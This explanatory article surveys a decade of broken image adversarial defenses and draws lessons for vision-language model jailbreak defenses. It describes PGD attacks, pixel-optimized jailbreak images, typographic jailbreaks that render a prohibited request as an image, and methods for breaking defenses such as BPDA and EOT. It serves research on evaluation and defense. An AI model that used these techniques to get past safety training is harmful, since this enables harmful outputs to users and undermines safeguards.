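# Lessons from a decade of broken image adversarial defenses for multimodal jailbreak defenses

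## What are adversarial images and multimodal jailbreaks?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that an otherwise accurate image classifier mislabels. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. Researchers have published defenses ever since, but attackers who knew how the defenses worked broke most of them.

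The same problem now affects vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Any chatbot that can discuss a photo uses one. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A multimodal jailbreak is an input of image and text that gets the model to give the harmful help anyway. Since 2023, researchers have published many such jailbreaks and many defenses against them. The defenses usually have test results that look good, as the early image defenses did.

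### Finding an adversarial example

Take a classifier with parameters $\theta$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model gets the image more wrong. Training pushes it down; an attacker pushes it up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as a search for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage within a limit:

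$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that the model mislabels. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, which is hard to see.

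The budget is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and results are meaningful only relative to it. An attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture a uniform gray, and then no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues still reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 of the range. That test used a single-step attack, which failed to find the uniform gray image.

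The usual tool for the search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the model more wrong.
3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
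4. Clip: wherever a pixel has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Optionally, start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the clipping,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is the same thing with one step of size $\varepsilon$.

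Mądry and colleagues also defended a network by training it on adversarial examples generated with PGD, a method called adversarial training. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy, meaning the share of inputs it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Because a better attack can lower the measured robust accuracy of the same network, the measurement is only an upper bound on the real value.

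All three of those attacks assume white-box access, which means the attacker knows the model's weights and the defense, and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. One option is then a transfer attack, where the attacker makes the adversarial example on another model and hopes that it also works on the target. The CIFAR-10 network scored 64.2% against seven-step PGD examples made on a separately trained copy. It scored 86.0% against examples made on a copy without adversarial training, which was barely below its score on clean images, so someone who ran only that test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

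Gray-box access is a middle case in which the attacker knows part of the system. It matters more for VLMs than for classifiers because developers often build VLMs from parts that anyone can download.

### How a VLM reads a picture

Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors; a common choice is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. A connector, sometimes a single matrix, maps those vectors into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors. The language model then reads the picture's vectors and the text's vectors as one sequence. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, write this as

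$$Y = f_\theta([H^i, H^t]), \qquad H^i = W \cdot \mathcal{I}(x^i), \qquad H^t = \mathcal{T}(x^t),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the vision encoder, $W$ the connector, $\mathcal{T}$ the text embedding, $f_\theta$ the language model and $Y$ the answer. To the language model, a picture is a run of extra "words" that appear in no dictionary.

Images give an attacker much more room than text. In MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023, an image takes up the space of 32 words. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow $10^{128}$ combinations, while the pixels of one small image allow about $10^{362507}$. Unlike words, pixels can also change in steps as small as 1/255, so the gradient can run from the model's answer back to the image.

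Safety training has mostly used text. The makers of an open VLM typically take a language model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further on images paired with descriptions or questions, with little or no safety data. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* that the vision encoder usually stays frozen during this process, so it never gets any safety training, and that the further training can make the language model stop refusing some harmful requests.

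Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, describe visual embeddings as "only semantically but not safely aligned". The vectors for a picture of a word mean roughly what the word means, but the model learned to refuse the word as text. To check this explanation, they plotted the last-layer vectors of harmless and prohibited questions. In two of three VLMs, the two kinds of question formed separate clusters when asked as text but overlapped when the key part was in a picture. In the third, CogVLM, they overlapped either way, so the explanation doesn't cover every model. All three systems date from 2023, and developers have worked on image safety since, but the imbalance seems to have lasted. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, still describe safety training as commonly strongest for text.

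### Jailbreaks made of optimized pixels

One kind of multimodal jailbreak is a direct descendant of the adversarial example. The attacker keeps PGD and swaps the loss. Where the old loss measured how wrong a label was, the new one measures how unlikely the model is to produce some harmful text. Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and looked for the image that made them most probable:

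$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\hat{x} \in B}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid \hat{x})$$

Here $B$ is the set of images the attacker may use: either everything within a budget around a photo of a panda, or any image at all. After 5,000 PGD steps they paired the result with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and read them by hand. These are the percentages of harmful answers from MiniGPT-4:

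| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimized, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimized, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Optimized, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Optimized, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimized text instead | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

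Surprisingly, the image made the model more willing to give instructions for crimes, even though the 66 sentences contained none. Optimized text of the same length was less effective and took about twelve times as much computation, although Qi and colleagues caution that better methods of searching over text might close the gap.

The attack's measured success rates got worse across the last two columns, even though its budget grew. A budget of 64/255 allows every image that a budget of 32/255 does, so the best attack image can't get worse. But the loss was computed on the 66 sentences and the test used the 40 instructions, so an image with a better loss can do worse on the test. In attacks on a classifier, the loss is much closer to what the test measures.

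Adversarial images were again less effective when transferred from other models than when made with white-box access to the target. On a separate test of toxic text completions, a version of the VLM LLaVA built on Meta's Llama 2 produced toxic text 9.2% of the time without an attack. Images made on two other VLMs raised that rate to 17.9% and 20.6%, while images made on LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3%.

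### Jailbreaks made of readable content

The other kind of attack needs no gradients. The image carries part of the request, either as text or as a picture of something the request refers to. FigStep (Gong et al.) renders a prohibited request as black text on a white background and pairs it with a harmless-sounding prompt that directs the model to the image. Across six open VLMs and 500 questions, asking in plain text produced harmful answers to 44.8% of the questions on average, while using FigStep produced them for 82.5%.

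To test whether the image or the wording caused the jailbreaks, Gong and colleagues gave three models 50 of the questions with the same content entirely as text. The text version worked on 60%, 30% and 0% of the questions. Moving the request into the image raised those rates to 92%, 90% and 82%.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of typed text and generated pictures in images. It paired each of 1,680 questions with three images, one showing a generated picture, one showing the question's key phrase in type, and one showing both. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 41.0% of the questions when they were asked in text alone, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the typed phrase and 72.1% with both, so nearly all of the increase came from the typed phrase.

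*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) grades images and texts by how openly they show harm. In the least obvious cases, the image and the question are harmless on their own but dangerous in combination. Seventeen models from 2024 and 2025 gave harmful answers to between 11% and 56% of the paper's 3,801 image-text pairs.

A perturbation budget does not apply to this second kind, since there is no original image to stay close to. The benchmarks are static attack sets, meaning fixed collections made without regard to the defenses later tested on them.

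Some attacks combine the two kinds, optimizing an image as the first kind does to hide harmful content as the second does. Shayegani and colleagues used gradients to make a harmless-looking image whose CLIP vectors nearly match those of a harmful picture, then paired it with a vague, harmless question. The attacker needs only the vision encoder, which is often public, and 10 to 15 minutes on a free-tier graphics processor.

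### Where a defense can act

A request passes through several stages, and people have put defenses at all of them.

- On the image. The system blurs, compresses or adds noise to the picture, or has a generative model redraw it, in the hope of wrecking a carefully tuned pixel pattern. A legible sentence tends to survive mild blurring, so this mostly targets the first kind of jailbreak.
- Inside the model. Developers train the vision encoder on adversarial images, train the whole VLM to refuse harmful pictures, or adjust its internal activations as it runs. Qi and colleagues considered adversarial training too expensive at the scale of large language models. They also noted that it assumes small perturbations, and a jailbreaker working alone has nobody to hide the perturbation from.
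- In the prompt. The system adds an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. On a small version of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 77% to 16% with one such sentence. Other models, worse at following instructions, gained less.
- In a guard, a separate classifier that blocks inputs before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. A guard can't help once attackers have the model's weights, because they will run it without the guard.

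### What the tests count

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. For a set $D$ of requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} I(Q_i),$$

where $I(Q_i)$ is 1 if the answer to request $Q_i$ counts as harmful and 0 otherwise. This looks simple, and two choices hide in it.

One is the judge, meaning the rule, model or person that decides whether an answer counts. Gong and colleagues distrusted automatic judges and read 66,000 responses themselves. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, after three engineers found its verdicts about as good as their own. The judge's criteria also matter. Liu and colleagues count political opinions as unsafe, along with legal, financial or medical advice that lacks a disclaimer. On the five topics these criteria cover, LLaVA-1.5-7B "failed" 79% to 95% of the time with no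 image, compared with at most 26% on the other eight. Those five topics account for most of that 41.0% baseline.

The other choice is the number of attempts. Gong and colleagues call an attack successful if any of five attempts works. On MiniGPT-4, the same attack has an ASR of about 60% with one attempt and 98% with ten. Qi and colleagues instead average over ten samples, so the two groups' percentages measure different things.

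A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a test also has to measure over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. The refusal rates in MM-SafetyBench and MME-Safety don't measure over-refusal, because the model is supposed to refuse their requests. Measuring it requires a separate set of harmless requests.

A low ASR can have several causes. The model may recognize harmful requests and decline them. It may also misread the image. CogVLM's ASR on plain-text questions was only 8.2%, largely because it answered that the image contained no such information. Or the attack may be weak, perhaps because it was made for another model, or because the defense made the gradients useless while adversarial images still existed nearby (gradient masking). Qi and colleagues found that DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model clean it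 up, neutralized their jailbreak images. They added that nobody knew whether it would withstand an adaptive attack, one designed after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. For every published defense tested only against old attacks, a low ASR could likewise mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

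## How many published image defenses failed, and which held?

Nobody has attacked every published image defense, so there is no overall failure rate. In a few studies, researchers attacked a batch of defenses knowing how each one worked. They bypassed all ten detectors in a 2017 study, seven of nine defenses in a 2018 study (one only partly), and all thirteen in a 2020 study. The two defenses that held in the 2018 study both used adversarial training.

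### Defensive distillation

One early defense looked close to a solution. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw class scores $z_i$ (the logits) into probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, added a temperature $T$ to it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Defensive distillation trains one network at a high temperature, which evens out its output probabilities. Those probabilities become the labels for a second network of the same size, which is also trained at the high temperature but then run at $T=1$. The defense cut the success rate of its developers' own attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) reported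 that the defense also stopped FGSM.

That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke the defense on MNIST. The distilled network had learned to produce logits about $T$ times larger than usual. At temperature 1, these gave probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, so the old attacks, which relied on the gradient, failed. Carlini and Wagner shrank the logits, made two other minor changes, and got the network to assign a wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of images.

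In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed with a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced three attacks that succeeded on 100% of images from both collections. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the old attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%, but it had no effect on how much the new attacks had to change an image. Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients, because digits that fooled an ordinary network strongly enough fooled the distilled one too.

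Distillation gave some protection, but far less than an attack success rate of 0.45% would suggest. The average change an attacker needed to make to an image, measured as Euclidean distance, grew from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

### Ten detectors

Some defenses try to detect adversarial images and reject them, rather than label them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from the first seven papers on this approach. Some detectors used a second network trained to spot adversarial images, and others looked for statistical oddities in the image or in the network's internal values. The paper considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has to train a copy.

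Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their authors had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, for example, built a detector by adding an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-digit classifier and retraining it. The new network caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits that Carlini and Wagner had made to fool the old one. But when they ran the same attack on the new network, treating "adversarial" as one more class to avoid, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, about which Grosse and colleagues had made no claims, a detector that caught 70% of the attacks also flagged 40% of ordinary images.

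How well the detectors worked depended on the test images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, attackers had to make slightly larger changes to evade some detectors, but on CIFAR-10 they could evade every detector with images that looked the same as the originals. Results on MNIST alone were therefore weak evidence that a defense worked.

### Nine defenses from one conference

By the end of 2017, researchers routinely tested defenses against multi-step attacks such as PGD, and new defenses seemed to survive them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. It excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

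Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that comes from the way a defense is built. Athalye and colleagues kept to the perturbation budget that each paper had set for itself, and got these results:

| Defense | Images | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
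| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95%, by version | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry et al.) | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

(A dash means that the study gives no claimed figure. The 45.8% is Mądry and colleagues' own result with twenty steps of PGD. ImageNet is a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.)

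The rows are not comparable. Most use a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1, but cascade adversarial training uses half that, and input transformations and Defense-GAN limit the Euclidean distance instead. The detector's developers had also told Athalye and colleagues that they didn't intend it as a defense.

Some of the original tests were plainly weak. Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, had been tested against only a single gradient step. The paper on random resizing and padding considered a stronger attack that accounts for many random choices at once, but dismissed it as "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and counted a success only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to zero.

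Defense-GAN was partially broken. It replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, on the theory that such a network produces only natural-looking images. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the network's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The real version searches imprecisely for the nearest image and so alters them. That imprecision seems to account for much of the remaining 55% accuracy, and it is a weak basis for security.

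### Thirteen defenses whose authors mostly knew better

To fix this, authors started to attack their own defenses properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper examines thirteen recent defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ten of which came with some adaptive test. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition, all under white-box access.

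"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" circumvented all thirteen defenses it tested, and twelve of the thirteen author teams confirmed the results. The attacks didn't always reduce accuracy to zero. Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%. But the same network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the defense added only 1.4 percentage points.

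Ensemble diversity is a failed defense whose original evaluation used too weak an attack. The method trained several networks together and rewarded them for differing in the probabilities they gave to incorrect classes, so that one adversarial image would be unlikely to fool them all. The reported robust accuracy was 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01. The design does not hide the gradient that PGD follows, but the evaluation ran PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel could therefore reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

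Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three tries per image 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back toward the original. Repeating this attack a few times brought accuracy to 0%. The original evaluation included several attacks, but three were closely related to PGD, so when one stopped too early the others did too.

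Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to hold. This defense uses one detector per class, trained on adversarial examples to judge whether an image belongs to that class. In one version, an ordinary classifier proposes a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it. An adaptive attack had already been designed for this setup. It first fools the classifier, then raises the score of whichever wrong class's detector was highest.

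The flaw is in that last step. If the classifier predicts "truck", only the truck detector matters, but the attack might use its budget to fool the dog detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time, pushed the classifier toward it, then pushed that same class's detector, and kept the best result across all classes. This lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The other version has no separate classifier and predicts the class whose detector scores highest. The original attack on this version could appear to improve by raising every detector's score equally, which doesn't change the prediction. A corrected attack lowered that version's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

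The evaluations of these two defenses had different flaws. One used an attack that targeted the right quantity but stopped too soon, while the other used an attack that targeted the wrong quantity and would have fallen short however long it ran.

All of this assumes an attacker with the model's weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested whether such defenses could stop a weaker attacker. Their strongest attacker had training data and could send images to the defense, then use its outputs to train an imitation. Seven of the nine defenses they tested improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. Four of the nine were also among the thirteen, so the two counts can't simply be added.

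Later attacks have often broken one defense at a time. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini broke AI-Guardian, a defense from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, using attack code that GPT-4 wrote under his direction. In 2024 he corrected one line of code in Sabre, a defense from that year's symposium, and reduced its robust accuracy to 0%.

### What the counts can't tell

The 2018 batch comes closest to a proper estimate of the failure rate because it covers every defense of its kind at one conference. Seven of the nine failed, but that result covers only one conference in one year. The 2017 batch consists of the earliest papers on detection, and early attempts tend to be weak.

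Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses for variety, keeping only one when two rested on the same idea or looked likely to fail in the same way. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so the thirteen weren't picked from a longer list because the attacks on them succeeded. But a sample chosen to illustrate different ideas can't show how common failure is, so breaking all thirteen doesn't mean that 100% of defenses fail. Published breaks of single defenses are even less informative about the rate, because a researcher who fails to break a defense has little to publish.

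A broader sample points the same way. *RobustBench*, which describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, reports a large-scale study using AutoAttack, an automated set of white-box and black-box attacks. The study improved on almost all of the original robustness tests. A test counts as improved even if it lowers a defense's measured accuracy by only two points, so this doesn't mean that almost all of the defenses broke. Overall, a defense from 2016 to 2020 that relied on a new trick and had been tested only by its authors probably offered much less robustness than they reported, though the size of the gap varied a lot.

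### Adversarial training held, at a price

Adversarial training is about the least clever idea in the 2018 table. Where ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training images, Mądry and colleagues looked for the lowest average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each one:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

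The inner maximum is the attacker's search from the previous section. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. The process isn't meant to hide the gradient. Attackers can still follow it, but they reach a wrong label less often.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Cascade adversarial training, a variant that makes some of its training examples on a previously trained network, also held, but its claimed accuracy was only 16%. That figure already came from a strong attack, so other attacks had little room to lower it.

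Adversarial training held only partially, since a network with 47% accuracy under attack still misclassifies more than half of the images. Each step of PGD needs another pass through the network and back, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images also drops, from about 95% with ordinary training to 87.3%. The protection is mostly against the kind of change used in training, so a network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may do badly against large changes to a few.

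A natural thought is to take adversarial training and add something on top. This has gone badly surprisingly often:

- Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, supposedly raised robust accuracy to 80% when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues' attack brought that to 30%, well below adversarial training alone.
- k-winners-take-all keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its authors reported 50.0% with adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues got it down to 0.16%.
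- ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. With adversarial training it ended at 32%, when the same kind of network reaches over 40% without it.

A likely cause is that the addition weakens the attack used in training, so the network trains on weak adversarial examples and doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

### Where the leaderboard stands

Progress since 2018 has come largely from doing more adversarial training. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the usual budget of 8/255, and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. That is a big gain over 47%, and it comes with nearly all of the lost accuracy on unaltered images restored. Training used 300 million synthetic images, or 5,000 for every image in CIFAR-10. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top entry used 50 million synthetic images and reached 42.66%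 robust accuracy, with 75.22% on unaltered images.

The CIFAR-10 entry comes from a 2024 paper by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues on how robustness grows with network size and the amount of data. They predicted that robustness would level off at around 90% however far both were scaled. They estimated that human performance would level off there too, because a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make the original object in such a small image unclear. The ten points above 90% may therefore reflect a flaw in the test. The sixteen or so points below 90% are a real gap, and by their estimate scaling alone is an impractical way to close it.

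MeanSparse, second on both lists, failed in the same way as earlier defenses, but on a smaller scale. It takes the best adversarially trained network and adds a step that flattens small variations in the network's internal signals. Under AutoAttack, this appeared to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that accounted for the added step lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, again below that of the original network.

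The leaderboard can catch this because its maintainers accept results from adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks sometimes do better. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and that on two of those four it only partly succeeded where their own attacks succeeded completely. RobustBench also excludes defenses that use randomness or run an optimization loop when they classify an image because, according to its documentation, such defenses often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The rankings therefore cover a fairly narrow family of methods.

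### Proofs held too, over a smaller range

The documentation makes an exception for defenses with provable guarantees, and its example is the work of Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) on randomized smoothing. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose that label wins with probability at least $p_A$ and every other label has probability at most $p_B$. Then no change with a Euclidean size below

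$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, for example, $R$ is about 0.32. Moving the image slightly only moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, which isn't enough to overturn a lopsided vote.

No future attack can break this guarantee inside the radius, whatever the attacker knows, apart from a small chance that the sampled votes gave a wrong estimate of the probabilities. That is a much stronger claim than surviving AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues deliberately excluded certified defenses, so the claim doesn't rest on surviving the studies above.

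To guarantee a prediction for a single image, Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of it, and the noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, they could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, that radius allows each pixel value to change by about a third of one brightness level, whereas the usual budget for attacks on CIFAR-10 allows eight levels.

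Neither approach has yet made large commercial systems safe from adversarial images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of ten public figures, using ordinary PGD on public CLIP models to make each person resemble each of the other nine in turn, within a perturbation limit of 8/255. They showed the 90 resulting images to Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. The four VLMs failed to recognize the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, even though the attackers had no access to the VLMs' weights.

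## Why did gradient masking make weak defenses look strong?

PGD searches for an adversarial image by following the gradient. If a defense makes the gradient zero, random or wrong, PGD can fail to find an adversarial image even when one exists, and the tester counts the image as correctly classified. A masked network can therefore get the same score as a robust one.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plotted how the loss of several CIFAR-10 networks changes along the gradient direction. In an undefended network, the loss rose sharply and stayed high, so following the gradient led to an adversarial example. In an adversarially trained network, it rose much less. In networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply right next to the image and then fell, so a large step in the gradient direction overshot the peak.

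Athalye and colleagues sorted the obfuscated gradients in defenses from the 2018 conference into three types (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding) and used a different technique against each.

### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defense contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because its calculations are numerically unstable.

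Take an image with a single pixel, of value 0.52. The defense rounds the pixel to the nearest 0.1, written $r(x)$, and the classifier computes a score:

$$s(x) = 10\,(r(x) - 0.45)$$

The pixel's value of 0.52 rounds to 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5. Any positive score means the label is correct. With a budget of 0.08, the attacker can change the pixel to any value from 0.44 to 0.60.

Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. For a pixel at 0.52, the gradient of the score is therefore zero, and every PGD step has length zero. The pixel is still at 0.52 after a thousand steps, so the defense looks perfect.

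The answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forward, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. Since $r(x) \approx x$, the attacker gives the rounding a slope of 1, which makes the gradient of the score 10. The attacker wants a lower score and so moves the pixel down, here in steps of 0.02:

| Pixel | After rounding | Score | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
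|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 10 |

The first three steps don't change the score, and the fourth flips the label. Without rounding, the label would flip at the same point, just below 0.45, so rounding adds no robustness.

For a real defense that passes the image through a preprocessor $g$ before the classifier $f$, with $g(x) \approx x$, the same trick reads

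$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Athalye and colleagues used it to break two of the input transformations they studied, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of color levels. When the preprocessor's output doesn't look like its input, the attacker needs a different smooth stand-in. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value $x$ into $l$ bits, where bit $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$. The stand-in for bit $k$ was $\min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1)$, which rounds up to the bit itself. The attack reduced accuracy to 1% at half the usual perturbation budget.

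An attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass, because using it on the forward pass too means attacking a different model from the one that will classify the image. When Athalye and colleagues used one on both passes, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective and the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

Gradients can also shatter without any unusual operation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were so confident that they output exactly 0 and 1, and the limits of floating-point arithmetic made their gradients zero. Defensive distillation had caused much the same problem nine years earlier. A modified loss function got around the problem.

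### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses resize the image at random or switch off random neurons. Each run then has a different gradient, so an attack step that works in one run may fail in the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average instead. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

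with $k$ new draws at every step. Averaging shrinks independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so 25 draws leave a fifth of it. The new draws matter. The developers of random resizing and padding had attacked their defense with a small, fixed set of patterns, and the resulting images worked on those patterns but not on others.

Averaging gradients with EOT does not always break a randomized defense. Athalye and colleagues had reported that EOT reduced stochastic activation pruning to 0% accuracy. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that this result came from a mistake. The real defense averages its output over many runs, but Carlini's reimplementation left that out, and he had to weaken the pruning to get accuracy on ordinary images back up to about 83%. Against the correct version, the attack mostly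 failed, even with more than 10,000 steps. When it aimed for a particular wrong label, it succeeded less than half the time.

A transfer attack revealed the masking. Adversarial images made on the same network without pruning fooled the defended network 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack did. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), keeping the pruning on the forward pass and dropping it from the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. They warn that BPDA often weakens an attack because it uses an incorrect gradient.

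### Vanishing and exploding gradients

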